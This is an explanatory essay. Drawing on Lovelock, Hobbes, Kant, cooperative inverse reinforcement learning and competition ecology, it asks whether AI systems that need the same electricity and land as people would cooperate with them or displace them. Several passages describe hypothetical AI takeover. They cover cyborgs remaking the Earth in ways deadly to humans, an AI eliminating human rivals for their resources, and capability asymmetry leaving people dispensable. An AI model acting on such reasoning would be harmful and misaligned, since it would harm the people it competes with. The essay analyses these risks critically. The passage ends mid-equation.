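# Does Shared Dependence on the Same Resources Align AI with Humans or Set Them Against Each Other?

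## Why would needing the same things make two parties want compatible things?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need electricity, chips, and land and cooling water for the data centres that house the chips. They also need a power grid and a climate stable enough to keep those data centres running. People need most of these things too. Some writers draw the hopeful conclusion that an AI system that depends on the same planet as its makers will want that planet in good condition, so the two will get along even if nobody manages to give the AI good values.

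The word "need" covers two relations here. Two parties have a *shared dependence* when both need the same third thing, such as electricity or land, and a *mutual dependence* when each needs something the other supplies. Two villages that pump from one aquifer share a dependence, while a village that grows grain and a village that mills it depend on each other. A village on the aquifer would have more water if its neighbour moved away, but the grain growers would have no flour if the millers did.

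### Lovelock's argument for peace

James Lovelock, a British scientist, made the hopeful argument most clearly. The Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s, holds that living things and their surroundings form one self-regulating system that keeps the Earth's temperature within the range that life can bear. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes Daisyworld, the 1983 computer model he used to illustrate this. In the model, a star slowly warms a planet on which black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do well while the planet is cold, and they warm it. As the temperature climbs, white daisies spread instead and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so the temperature stays stable even though no daisy aims at any particular temperature.

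In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock expected today's AI to give rise to what he called cyborgs, beings made wholly of engineered materials, as self-sufficient as any organism and thousands of times more intelligent than people. In an extract from the book, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he argued that the sun keeps growing hotter, that the cyborgs will need a cool Earth as much as anyone, and that organic life keeps it cool. They will therefore need "us and the whole organic world". He concluded that humans and machines will not go to war because "we need each other".

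Lovelock hedged this more than the slogan suggests, saying that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least". He also expected them to see people roughly as people see plants, as creatures that perceive and act extremely slowly, and he imagined cyborg scientists exhibiting live humans the way London's Kew Gardens exhibits plants. He found this reassuring because, as he pointed out in Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interview on the eve of his hundredth birthday, people like plants and have all kinds of relationships with them. That's true, but the curators at Kew decide how many plants to keep and where, so the peace he had in mind could leave humans with a very small share.

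A more recent version appears in *Integrating Interdependence into AI Alignment*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong. *Alignment* here means the degree to which an AI system gives weight to human interests for their own sake. The site's automatic screen rejected the post under a rule against text written with AI help, so it doesn't represent anyone's official view, but it states the hope clearly. It argues that human preferences are a shaky foundation for alignment because a clever system can learn to game them, while facts about dependence are harder to game. On this view, an agent that models the world accurately will notice that it depends on ecological and social systems and that damage to them limits it in turn, so "coherent self-interest" recommends the flourishing of everyone in those systems.

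Even an agent with a perfect model of the web would protect the parts that keep it running, and those parts may not include people. Another forum post, *Instrumental convergence and human extinction*, in effect acknowledges this. It suggests that an AI that wants to learn and grow might cooperate with humans if the relationship is symbiotic, but that an AI with the same goal might instead eliminate its rivals and take their resources. dnhkng's blog essay *The Silicon Leash* at least identifies a specific link, arguing that advanced AI will need the chip supply chain that people run. Economists and lawyers have developed stricter versions of the hope that shared needs lead to compatible aims, based on trade and bargaining.

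### Two men who want the same thing

Hobbes raised the objection to all this in *Leviathan* in 1651. He started from the rough equality of human beings. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so every man has about the same hope of getting what he wants. If two men then desire a thing "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy", they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Mostly they are after their own survival. They come into conflict because they are so alike, and neither has to be wicked or hold strange values.

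Hobbes then added mistrust, which he called diffidence. Each man knows what the other wants, so each has a reason to strike first, even if he would have been content with a modest share. People who know they want the same thing can therefore threaten each other before anyone runs short of it.

Economists would call what Hobbes's two men want a *rival resource*, meaning that one party's use of it leaves less for the other. Well water and electricity are both rival. Rivalry alone need not cause trouble, since two people can breathe the same air all day without running short. Trouble starts when a rival resource is also a *limiting resource*, the one whose shortage holds back a population's growth. It also grows with *niche overlap*, the degree to which two populations use the same resources in the same way, place and time. A household that runs its washing machine at noon and a data centre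 that does its heavy computing at 3 a.m. both need the grid, but they overlap less than two households cooking dinner at seven. For biological species, the extreme outcome is competitive exclusion, in which one population displaces the other.

Hobbes thought common wants could lead to peace as well as war. The passions he lists as inclining men to peace include the fear of death, the desire for the things that make life comfortable, and the hope of getting them by work, and nearly everybody has all of these. For him, the outcome depends on whether there is a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Lovelock in effect gives that role to Gaia. Gaia can usefully give both sides something to fear, but it enforces cooperation poorly because it can't single out the party that breaks the bargain. A sovereign can, by imposing a *sanction*, a loss that falls on a partner that takes without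 giving. An overheating planet hurts both parties, and if machines broke the bargain and turned out to tolerate heat better than people do, the people who kept it would be hurt more.

Kant made the same point with a joke in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He was attacking the argument that, because everyone desires happiness, the pursuit of it could serve as a universal moral law. He replied that such a law would produce the opposite of harmony, because people would not all be willing the same thing. Each person wants his own welfare, which may or may not fit with other people's. Kant compared the resulting "harmony" to the French king Francis I's promise to his rival, the emperor Charles V, that he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted. Both wanted Milan. They fought over the city constantly, and it regularly changed hands, according to *Emperor Charles V*, a history page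 on the Habsburg dynasty.

*My cousin Francis and I are perfectly agreed*, a mailing-list message on the origin of the quip, traces one later wording to an English review of 1853. In it, Charles says of Francis and Milan that "he wants it for himself and so do I". Adding "for himself" specifies who would get Milan, which makes it easier to see that the two men want incompatible things.

"I want the water" behaves in the same way. You and I can use the same sentence to express our wants, but "I" picks out whoever is speaking, so my want is satisfied when I have the water and yours when you do. Suppose a well gives *R* litres a day, of which you take *a* and I take *b*, and the same function *u* describes how each of us values water. You want *u*(*a*) to be high and I want *u*(*b*) to be high. Since *a* + *b* = *R*, every litre more for you is a litre less for me. Our interests are therefore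 opposed even though our value functions are identical, and we would get on better if we valued different things, for example if I drank only milk.

### Coffee for whom?

AI researchers ran into this point when they asked what a helpful robot should learn from watching people. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that the robot shouldn't simply adopt those goals as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning will learn a desire for coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that copied the desire would compete with the person for the coffee.

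Their remedy is to make the robot work for the human's benefit and learn what the human wants. They describe a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's reward, which the human knows and the robot has to find out. In one example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The human gives paperclips a weight between 0 and 1 and staples the remainder. If the robot knew the weight, its best choice would be all paperclips above 5/9, all staples below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. Any use the robot might have for the products doesn't affect that choice.

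*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) puts Russell's idea in everyday terms, saying that the robot should discover how important coffee is, "not to itself, of course", but to the human. Russell applies the same idea to survival in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He considers the rule in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics that a robot should preserve its own existence unnecessary. Under Russell's principle, the machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences, and it would look after itself only as far as doing so served that purpose.

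An aligned machine still uses power that others then can't use. But it draws that power to produce something people benefit from, so when a hospital needs the electricity more, the machine has a reason to give way. A machine that wants electricity for itself has no such reason, however well it understands what people on the same grid want. A machine that merely has the same needs as people is therefore in the position of Francis I, who wanted Milan for himself, as Charles V did.

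### Needing the same thing and needing each other

Wanting the same thing doesn't always set people at odds, because some resources are non-rival. When one ship uses a lighthouse, there is just as much light for the next ship. In the notation above, two parties who care about the Earth's temperature *T* both try to raise *u*(*T*), and there's no *a* and *b* to divide. Combining the distinction between rival and non-rival resources with the one between shared and mutual dependence gives four cases.

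| | **Shared dependence** (both need the same third thing) | **Mutual dependence** (each needs what the other supplies) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival resource** | Two farmers pump from one well in a drought. If one leaves, the other has more water. | A baker and a dairy farmer swap bread for milk. If one leaves, the other goes without. |
| **Non-rival resource** | Two ships steer by the same lighthouse. If one leaves, nothing changes for the other. | Two colleagues teach each other their languages. If one leaves, the other stops learning. |

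One party's *stake* in another is how much its own success rises or falls with the other's, when nothing else changes. The farmers at the well have a negative stake in each other, while the baker and the dairy farmer have a positive one. The ships have no stake in each other, because one could sink without harming the other. Their fortunes rise and fall together only because both are in danger when the lamp fails. A common interest in a non-rival good gives each party a reason to look after the good, but a reason to look after the other party only if the other helps with the upkeep.

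Real pairs often fit several cells at once. People and AI systems compete for the same electricity, but they also depend on each other. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists data, energy, maintenance and legal permission among the things AI systems need from people, while people rely on AI systems for search, prediction and much else. Some of what people supply is non-rival. One model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats human repair work this way, because a patch to shared software serves every copy of an AI that runs on it, and adding copies doesn't reduce the repair each one gets. In that model, an AI population that cannot recover from shocks without human help would endanger itself by wiping out its helpers. Shared use of electricity provides no comparable protection.

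Even mutual dependence can leave one side badly off, and three terms help explain when. The *no-interaction baseline* is how well a party would do if the other did not exist. A *mutualism* is a relationship in which each party does better than that. The *disagreement point*, which is easy to confuse with the baseline, is what a party gets if bargaining fails and the other party is still there. Suppose I live alone beside a well that yields ten litres a day, so my baseline is ten litres. A stronger neighbour arrives and offers me four. If we fight over the well instead, I'll end up with two. I should accept the offer, but I'll still be six litres worse off than if the neighbour had never come. Both sides can therefore willingly accept an agreement that falls well short of a mutualism.

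A relationship can fall short of mutualism on either side. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) does not count a relationship as mutualism if the AI would do better without humans. How much the AI would lose without them depends on its *independence*, θ, the fraction of its output that an AI population could maintain without human help. Human cooperation accounts for the remaining 1 − θ. At θ = 0, the AI produces nothing without human help. At θ = 1, the AI no longer needs people, though they may still share a planet and a power grid.

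### Lovelock's two claims

In these terms, Lovelock's argument combines two claims. The first is that people and cyborgs depend on the same non-rival good. Both want a cool Earth, and one party can enjoy the climate without using it up. The second is that cyborgs need what organisms supply to have a cool Earth. "We need each other" expresses the second claim, but the argument is persuasive mostly because of the first.

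The claim about climate is sound but limited, because a planet has only one climate at a time and both parties have to want the same one. Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, reads *Novacene* as predicting that AIs may collaborate with people at first and later remake the Earth to suit synthetic life, quite possibly in ways deadly to us. For example, people need oxygen, but a machine might prefer less of it to reduce corrosion. A shared interest in a cool planet also doesn't give AIs a reason to keep people on it. Lovelock told Powell that humans are causing global heating and that part of the problem is that "there's just too many of us", and a cyborg that cared only about the temperature could agree.

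So the argument depends on the claim about need, which is stronger for plants than for people. Lovelock told Science Focus that the plant kingdom must stay because something has to capture sunlight and turn it into energy and food. Asked about humans, he placed their function "more on the intelligence level", but a being that thinks ten thousand times faster than we do would seem to have little need for human intelligence. The London Review of Books' reviewer found it "not at all clear" that humans are necessary to help control the climate, and wondered whether the cyborgs would keep us for nostalgic reasons.

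Lovelock also saw ways the need for plants might end. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, a reader's summary with page references, lists two: the cyborgs might ask why they should stay on Earth, or they might replace photosynthesis with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen. The interview with Science Focus contains a third. Asked why people will need the cyborgs, Lovelock answered that they could shield the Earth from the brightening sun with reflective mirrors. This service would make the dependence mutual for a while, but a civilisation that can cool the planet with mirrors has much less need of forests and plankton to do it.

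## What happens to species that need the same resources?

Lovelock's daisies keep their planet at a temperature that suits both colours, but a black daisy and a white one can't both grow on the same patch of ground. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that this kind of competition is usually most severe between similar forms. Species of the same genus tend to have similar habits and constitutions, so he expected them to compete harder where they meet than species of different genera do.

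Most of Darwin's examples, which are reproduced on Darwin Online, describe one animal replacing a close relative. One species of swallow spread over parts of the United States while another declined. Missel-thrushes increased in parts of Scotland while song-thrushes became scarcer, and in Russia a small Asiatic cockroach drove out a larger one. Darwin thought this happened because similar species fill "nearly the same place in the economy of nature", though he admitted that probably nobody could say exactly why one species had replaced another in any single case. One species can also spread while another declines without the two competing, for example if a change in farming suits one thrush better than the other.

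### Two species in one tube

The Moscow biologist Georgy Gause removed that doubt in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) by growing species alone and together under the same conditions. He used *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled creatures that eat bacteria. He put five cubic centimetres of salt solution in a small tube and added 20 individuals of one species, or 20 of each of two. Every day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of the contents, and counted and discarded the animals in it. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the remaining animals sank, and replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing a measured dose of bacteria, which could not multiply in the solution.

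His main pair was *P. caudatum* and the smaller *P. aurelia*. Because they differ in size, he compared their total volumes. Grown separately on the same ration, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Doubling the bacteria roughly doubled both populations, which confirmed that food was the limiting resource.

When the two species shared a tube, *P. aurelia* reached about 65 units and *P. caudatum* about 25 by the fifth day. A unit of *P. caudatum* eats as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what the ration could support. After that, one species could grow only at the other's expense. Each daily sample removed a tenth of both populations, which freed some food. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster and took more than its share of that food, so *P. caudatum* gradually died out.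 Neither species attacked the other. In every run of this kind, one species eventually displaced the other completely.

For the first few days, though, *P. caudatum* had grown slightly better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the two species together brought the bacteria closer to a density that suits *Paramecium*. *P. aurelia* helped it while food was plentiful and harmed it once food ran short. The winner also depended on the conditions. The bacterium Gause used as food produced waste that hindered *P. caudatum*. When he and two colleagues later left that bacterium out, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated the animals' own waste better, so either could win depending on which advantage mattered more.

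Gause did find one combination that lasted, which he described in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936). *P. aurelia* lived with a third species, *P. bursaria*, in tubes containing both bacteria and yeast. Both species could swim anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* fed more on bacteria floating near the top and *P. bursaria* more on yeast that had settled at the bottom. If he disturbed their proportions, they usually returned to the earlier balance. Textbooks tend to pair *P. bursaria* with *P. caudatum* instead, as in the figure in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, where *P. caudatum* survives with *P. bursaria* but dies out with *P. aurelia*.

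Feeding in different places may be only part of the explanation. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell, and experimenters can remove them. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports that *P. bursaria* coexisted with a competitor for the same bacteria as long as it had its algae, but that one species drove out the other when the algae were removed. The algae seem to feed their host, so it depends less on the shared bacteria.

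Ecologists generalised results like these into the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species cannot live on the same limiting resource in the same way indefinitely in a constant environment. Justus (2019), in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche*, objects that Gause's own explanation makes little use of niches and that ecologists have never agreed on what a niche is. For Charles Elton, all the carnivores that eat small mammals could share one niche, which makes the principle false, since stoats and owls both eat voles. Joseph Grinnell thought it axiomatic that no two species in one place have the same niche, which makes the principle untestable, because whenever two species coexist we can conclude that their niches must have differed. It's more useful to measure how much each species harms the other.

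### A model of competition

Gause did this with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had worked out in the 1920s. In their usual modern form, they are:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ (1 − (*N*₁ + α₁₂*N*₂) / *K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ (1 − (*N*₂ + α₂₁*N*₁) / *K*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their growth rates when nothing limits them. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are their carrying capacities, the sizes each population reaches without the other. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, relative to the effect of one more individual of species 1. Gause's 1.64 is one such coefficient.

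Suppose the carrying capacities are 100 and 80 and both coefficients are 0.5. Growth stops when the brackets equal zero, which happens when *N*₁ + 0.5*N*₂ = 100 and *N*₂ + 0.5*N*₁ = 80. The solution is *N*₁ = 80 and *N*₂ = 40. The two species coexist, and if something disturbs them they return to these numbers. Ecologists call such a pair stable, meaning only that neither species disappears. Both populations are still smaller than they would be without the other species, and the second is only half as large.

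If both coefficients rise to 0.9, species 1 ends at 100 and species 2 dies out. When species 1 is at its full 100, it takes up the equivalent of 90 of species 2's places. Species 2 has only 80, so it shrinks even when very few of its members are left. When species 2 is at its full 80, it takes up only 72 of species 1's 100 places, so species 1 can still grow.

*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives the coefficients from what the species consume, using a model by the American ecologist Robert MacArthur. For each resource, the calculation multiplies how much the first species gains from it by how fast the second depletes it, gives more weight to resources that renew slowly, and adds up the results. Species with no resource in common have a coefficient of zero. If everything else is equal, two populations that share a slow-growing forest compete more strongly than two that share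 fast-growing grass.

### Living on the least

The Lotka–Volterra equations don't show which of two species can better survive on a scarce resource. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (2011) recounts how, between 1972 and 1982, MacArthur, León and Tumpson, and David Tilman developed a rule for this: the species that can live on the lowest level of the limiting resource excludes the rest.

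To see why, suppose that a population grows at a rate of *rR*/(*K* + *R*) − *m* per head, where *R* is the amount of resource available and *m* is the rate of loss through death. The maximum growth rate is *r*. *K* is no longer a carrying capacity here but the resource level at which growth before losses reaches half its maximum. *Biodiversity and robustness of large ecosystems* (2018) uses a growth term of this form. The population stops changing when growth equals loss, and solving for *R* gives the level it needs to hold steady:

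*R*\* = *Km* / (*r* − *m*)

For example, two algae might both lose 20% of their population a day, so *m* = 0.2. Alga A has *r* = 1 and *K* = 10 milligrams of nutrient per litre, so its *R*\* is 10 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.5. Alga B has *r* = 0.6 and *K* = 2, so its *R*\* is 2 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 1. When the water holds 50 milligrams per litre, A grows much faster, with net growth of 63% a day against 38% for B. As both multiply, the nutrient level falls. At 2.5 milligrams per litre, A can only just replace its losses, while B is still growing and using up nutrient. B brings the level down to 1 milligram per litre, where A dies out because it grows by only 9% a day while losing 20%.

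No nutrient level would let both species hold steady. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) sets out the general proof. Each species needs the resource to stay at the particular level where its growth equals its losses, and a single resource can't be at two levels at once. The loser starves because the winner can survive on less of the resource. This danger differs somewhat from the one Hobbes described, since the winner gains nothing by striking first and needn't know that the loser exists.

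Laboratory tests of the rule have mostly supported it. Many used plankton, but in the experiment in *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, pairs of mosquito species competed as larvae for a limited supply of detritus, and an index of *R*\* predicted which species competed better. Ecologists have tested the rule less on land, where its assumption that all species draw on the resource at the same time often fails. A tall tree, for example, gets light before the shrub beneath it does. In the model in *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019), two species can share one limiting resource if the one that reaches it first also needs more of it, because the other can live on what is left.

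### Overlap and advantage

When do two competitors coexist, then? Peter Chesson, an ecologist, gave a condition that combines how much they overlap with how evenly matched they are. Niche overlap, ρ, compares the harm that species do to each other with the harm they do to themselves. In the notation above it is √(α₁₂α₂₁), so it was 0.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second. The fitness ratio, κ, compares how well the two withstand competition overall. *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* calculates both quantities from the competition coefficients. When the two coefficients are equal, κ is simply *K*₁/*K*₂. The species coexist if

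ρ < κ < 1/ρ.

*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* states that competitors can coexist only if they are more similar in average fitness than in niche. Two more examples show why overlap alone doesn't determine the outcome.

| Carrying capacities | Overlap ρ | Fitness ratio κ | 1/ρ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 | Both survive, at 80 and 40 |
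| 100 and 80 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.11 | The second dies out |
| 100 and 95 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 | Both survive, at about 76 and 26 |
| 100 and 45 | 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.00 | The second dies out |

Two species with carrying capacities of 100 and 95 can coexist even when their needs overlap by 0.9. If the capacities are 100 and 45, the weaker species dies out at an overlap of only 0.5. A large advantage can therefore eliminate a competitor whose needs are fairly different, and species with very similar needs can coexist if neither has much of an advantage.

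In one laboratory community, differences in fitness mattered more than overlap in niche. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* paired strains of baker's yeast with strains of a bacterium and measured how readily the weaker partner could increase from low numbers. Differences in fitness explained 48% of the variation in this ability, while differences in niche explained 8.5%. The study covered only two species in one setting, so the balance could easily differ elsewhere.

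Whether competing species coexist also depends on the scale considered. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* applied Chesson's condition to two small flowering plants that grow in the same remnants of oak savanna. In both wet and dry soil, the native plant could invade a patch full of its introduced relative. The native excludes the introduced plant within individual patches, but both can be found on the same hillside.

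Chesson's condition also doesn't account for chance. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) models births and deaths as random, and shows that one species can still die out in a mixture that is stable under the equations. The risk grows as the species' niches overlap more. The 26 individuals that persist indefinitely in the table might therefore soon die out in a real pond.

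### How often do species compete in the wild?

Test-tube experiments and equations can show that competition is possible. To find out how common it is, ecologists remove or add a suspected competitor in the field and see whether the other species does better or worse. In 1983 Joseph Connell and Thomas Schoener each published a review of such experiments. Schoener found competition in 90% of 164 studies and in 76% of the species. Connell reviewed fewer studies and found competition in most of them, in somewhat more than half of the species, and in about two-fifths of the individual experiments. Much of this difference comes from what each counted. A species may compete in one season or on one shore but not the next, so it may count as a competitor even if most of the experiments on it found no competition.

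Both counts probably overstate how common competition is among species picked at random. Ecologists tend to test pairs they already suspect of competing, and a clear effect is easier to publish than no effect. Species may also be too scarce to run short of resources. *Some Mechanisms Producing Structure in Natural Communities*, an earlier survey of field experiments, concluded that predators often prevent competition by keeping numbers down, and that harsh weather does so less often. When competition does occur, it can wipe out a local population. In artificial rock pools, three common species of zooplankton died out more often when they shared a pool with competitors.

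Chesson's condition allows a more exact test. If species coexist because their niches differ, each should suffer more from crowding by its own kind than by others. Two reviews of plant experiments in 1992 found no sign of this. Adler, Smull and colleagues repeated the test with more data in *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (2018), screening over 5,400 publications and finding only 39 that measured both effects in a usable way. In about two-thirds of the pairs, plants harmed both their own kind and the other species, and in those pairs the harm to their own kind was four to five times stronger. The average overlap ρ was 0.21. By Chesson's condition, two species with that overlap could differ almost fivefold in fitness and still coexist.

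This is good evidence that plants living together have fairly separate niches, but weaker evidence about species that have only just met. Most of the data came from common species in settled communities, where pairs that could not coexist may have stopped living together long ago. Experiments that changed the number of neighbours gave a higher average overlap, 0.37, and a set of 97 pairs of Californian annuals that Adler and colleagues had not included gave 0.85. Adler and colleagues note that competition between species may also be stronger just after a new species arrives or the environment changes. A fast-growing population of AI systems would be a new arrival, so the low overlap among established plant species is weak reassurance about AI.

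Animals don't always follow the pattern either. According to *Predator interference and complexity–stability in food webs*, an examination of 193 interactions among plant-eating insects found that other species did at least as much harm as an insect's own kind in about 60% of cases. The harm can also fall mainly on one species. *Interspecific Competition for Shelters in Territorial and Gregarious Intertidal Grazers* describes a 125-day experiment in arenas on a rocky shore with two kinds of limpet-like grazers that need the same crevices. The smaller grazer, *S. lessoni*, grew no more slowly when more of its own kind were added, but it grew much more slowly when just two of the larger *F. crassa* were added. *F. crassa* did about equally well with or without *S. lessoni*.

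The evidence for Darwin's claim about relatives is mixed. When Violle and colleagues (2011) grew ten species of single-celled predators in pairs, close relatives drove each other out more often and more quickly than distant ones. Godoy and colleagues (2014), who measured the Californian annuals, found almost the reverse. Relatedness did not predict how much the plants' niches differed, but distant relatives were less evenly matched as competitors, so close relatives should coexist more easily. Both results can be true, because close relatives may have similar needs, which makes exclusion more likely, and similar competitive strength, which makes it less likely. *Morphologically Cryptic Amphipod Species Are "Ecological Clones"* mapped four species of small crustacean in Istria and found that the ranges of distant relatives overlapped more than those of sister species. This fits Darwin's claim,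 but sister species might also live apart because they arose in different places.

### How competitors live side by side

The best-known example of resource partitioning, in which species divide up a resource, is MacArthur's 1958 study of five warbler species that all catch insects in the same spruce forests of the north-eastern United States. They seemed to violate the exclusion principle, so MacArthur divided the trees into zones and timed how long each bird fed in each one. The Cape May warbler spent much of its time on the outer twigs near the top, the bay-breasted warbler kept more to the interior at middle height, and the yellow-rumped warbler often fed low down. The species also moved through the branches differently, so they probably met different insects.

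MacArthur watched the birds but did not remove any, so he could not show that competition had caused the division or that the division reduced competition. Connell later ranked the kinds of evidence for competition, with field experiments at the top and comparisons of resource use at the bottom. *Spatial and Dietary Overlap Creates Potential for Competition between Red Snapper* applies his ranking to two fish that share food and reefs, and concludes that overlap shows only a potential for competition until someone manipulates the fish in a field experiment.

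Connell argued in 1980 that to show that species such as the warblers once competed fiercely and then evolved apart, one would have to establish that they had diverged, that competition had caused the divergence, and that the difference was genetic. He found little support for the idea, and thought it likely only in communities with few species, where the same two competitors meet generation after generation. Dividing up resources can let competitors coexist, but competition may not produce that division before the weaker species disappears.

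Coexistence is harder to explain among plankton than among warblers, which can divide up a tree. Dozens of species of algae may live together in the sunlit water near the surface of a lake, even though the water is well mixed and they need roughly the same few nutrients. In 1961, G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton and proposed that conditions change before any species has time to displace the others.

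Algae A and B from the earlier example show how this could work. A grows faster when there are more than 10 milligrams of nutrient per litre, and B grows faster when there are fewer. If a storm stirs up nutrients every few weeks, A becomes more common after each storm and B recovers as the nutrients run low. With storms of the right size and spacing, neither ever eliminates the other. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) finds this kind of coexistence in its equations, and notes that ecologists have observed the underlying trade-off in real phytoplankton, between growing fast when nutrients are plentiful and growing well when they are scarce. If the supply became steady, B would outcompete A as before.

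Other explanations work even without a changing climate. *Struggle for Existence* (2018), a mathematical paper that borrows Gause's title, lists several, including circular networks of competitors. In these, one species beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so no single species is the best. In some resource models, populations also rise and fall by themselves, which creates lean and rich periods. All of these explanations drop one of the conditions of the exclusion principle, either a constant environment or a single ranking of competitors. The paradox is therefore better evidence that lakes seldom meet the principle's conditions than that the principle is false.

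### Neighbours that help

Plants in harsh places may even be better off with neighbours that use the same water and soil. A desert shrub takes up water that a seedling could have used, but it also shades the seedling. On a cold mountain, a cushion of low plants shelters other plants from the wind. In 1994, Mark Bertness and Ragan Callaway proposed that such help becomes more common as conditions become more severe, which ecologists call the stress-gradient hypothesis.

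Callaway and colleagues (2002) tested whether neighbours help plants more in harsher conditions by removing the neighbours of 115 plant species at 11 mountain sites around the world. At lower, milder elevations, plants mostly did better without neighbours, while at higher, harsher elevations they mostly did worse. Maestre and colleagues (2005) pooled field results from dry regions and found no consistent shift of this kind. The results depended on how experimenters had measured both stress and plant success. A 2013 analysis by He and colleagues of 727 tests from around the world found broad support for a weaker version of the idea. As stress increased, neighbours went from harming survival to improving it, but their effects on growth and reproduction mostly just became less harmful.

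Neighbours also affected survival and growth differently in a field test on native prairie, which isn't an extreme environment. In *Evaluating the Relationship between Competition and Productivity within a Native Grassland*, seedlings without neighbours grew 17.3 times larger than seedlings with them, yet 55% of the seedlings with neighbours survived, against 47% of those without. The survival figures alone would suggest that neighbours help, even though the difference in size reflects some of the strongest competition in this literature. The amount of water did not significantly change the neighbours' effect on survival, which counts against the simple idea that drought alone turns competitors into helpers. Competition also persists at the cold end of a species' range, as the title of *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* reports.

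Such help is fairly common. In data from Adler and colleagues, one species benefited another in 26% of observations, although the plants almost always harmed their own kind. The shrub helps because it supplies shade, which the seedling needs and can't make for itself, just as some strains of yeast supply each other with nutrients. But the two plants also compete for water, and they still do once the seedling has grown tall enough to do without shade.

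Suppose the same resource limits the growth of two populations, and whatever one uses is unavailable to the other. If neither supplies anything the other needs, an ecologist would expect at least one to do worse than it would alone. Whether one dies out depends on how evenly matched they are, how steady the supply is, and whether the weaker one can live on something else.

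## When do competitors become partners, and what ends the partnership?

Two populations that live on the same scarce resource can still do better together if each makes something the other lacks. They keep competing while they trade, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. This is hard to measure in desert shrubs, because researchers can't easily remove either the shade the shrubs give or their demand for water. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) built a pair of competitors in which they could change the value of the trade without changing the competition.

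### Two yeasts that feed each other

Both partners were engineered strains of baker's yeast. Strain T could not make tryptophan but made more leucine than it needed. Strain L could not make leucine but made too much tryptophan. Yeast needs both amino acids to build proteins, and each strain leaked its surplus into the liquid, where the other could take it up. The strains were otherwise nearly identical and ate the same sugar in the same small wells, so their niches overlapped almost completely. Without the exchange, one should have driven out the other.

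Each day the researchers moved a tenth of every culture into fresh liquid. A population had to grow tenfold in a day, about 3.3 doublings, or it would shrink and eventually vanish. The researchers also added free tryptophan and leucine, always in a ratio of one to eight (roughly the ratio inside a yeast cell), and varied only the total amount. On its own, strain T needed at least 2 micromoles of tryptophan per litre to survive, and strain L needed at least 32 micromoles of leucine per litre.

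With 1 micromole of tryptophan and 8 of leucine per litre, each strain died alone but survived with the other. With 8 and 64 micromoles, either could live alone, but each grew more with the other. With 32 and 256, strain T did worse with its partner than alone, while strain L did about equally well either way.

Hoek and colleagues then raised the amount of added amino acids in 16 steps, from none up to 200 and 1,600 micromoles. Both strains died out when nothing was added, even when grown together, and with a little they survived only together. Over a narrow range above that, one strain needed its partner, while the other benefited but could survive without it. With more, both benefited, although either could have survived alone. At higher levels, one strain gained at the other's expense, and then both did worse than they would have alone, though neither disappeared. In the richest liquid,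 one strain drove out the other. Some cultures had not settled after a week, so the researchers estimated their end points from how fast each strain was growing. Proportions shift slowly in rich liquid, so the final exclusion is partly a projection.

The strains had the same genes in every well and competed for the same sugar throughout. Only the amount each could get without the other varied. The trend runs in the same direction as the one Callaway and colleagues found on mountains, where neighbours helped most in the harshest places, but here the experimenters controlled the cause.

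### A model of the trade

Two equations reproduce most of this. Write *T* and *L* for the sizes of the two populations and *a* for the amount of free amino acid:

d*T*/d*t* = *r*₁*T* · (*L* + *a*)/(*L* + *a* + κ) · (1 − *T* − *L*) − δ*T*

d*L*/d*t* = *r*₂*L* · (β*T* + *a*)/(β*T* + *a* + κ) · (1 − *T* − *L*) − δ*L*

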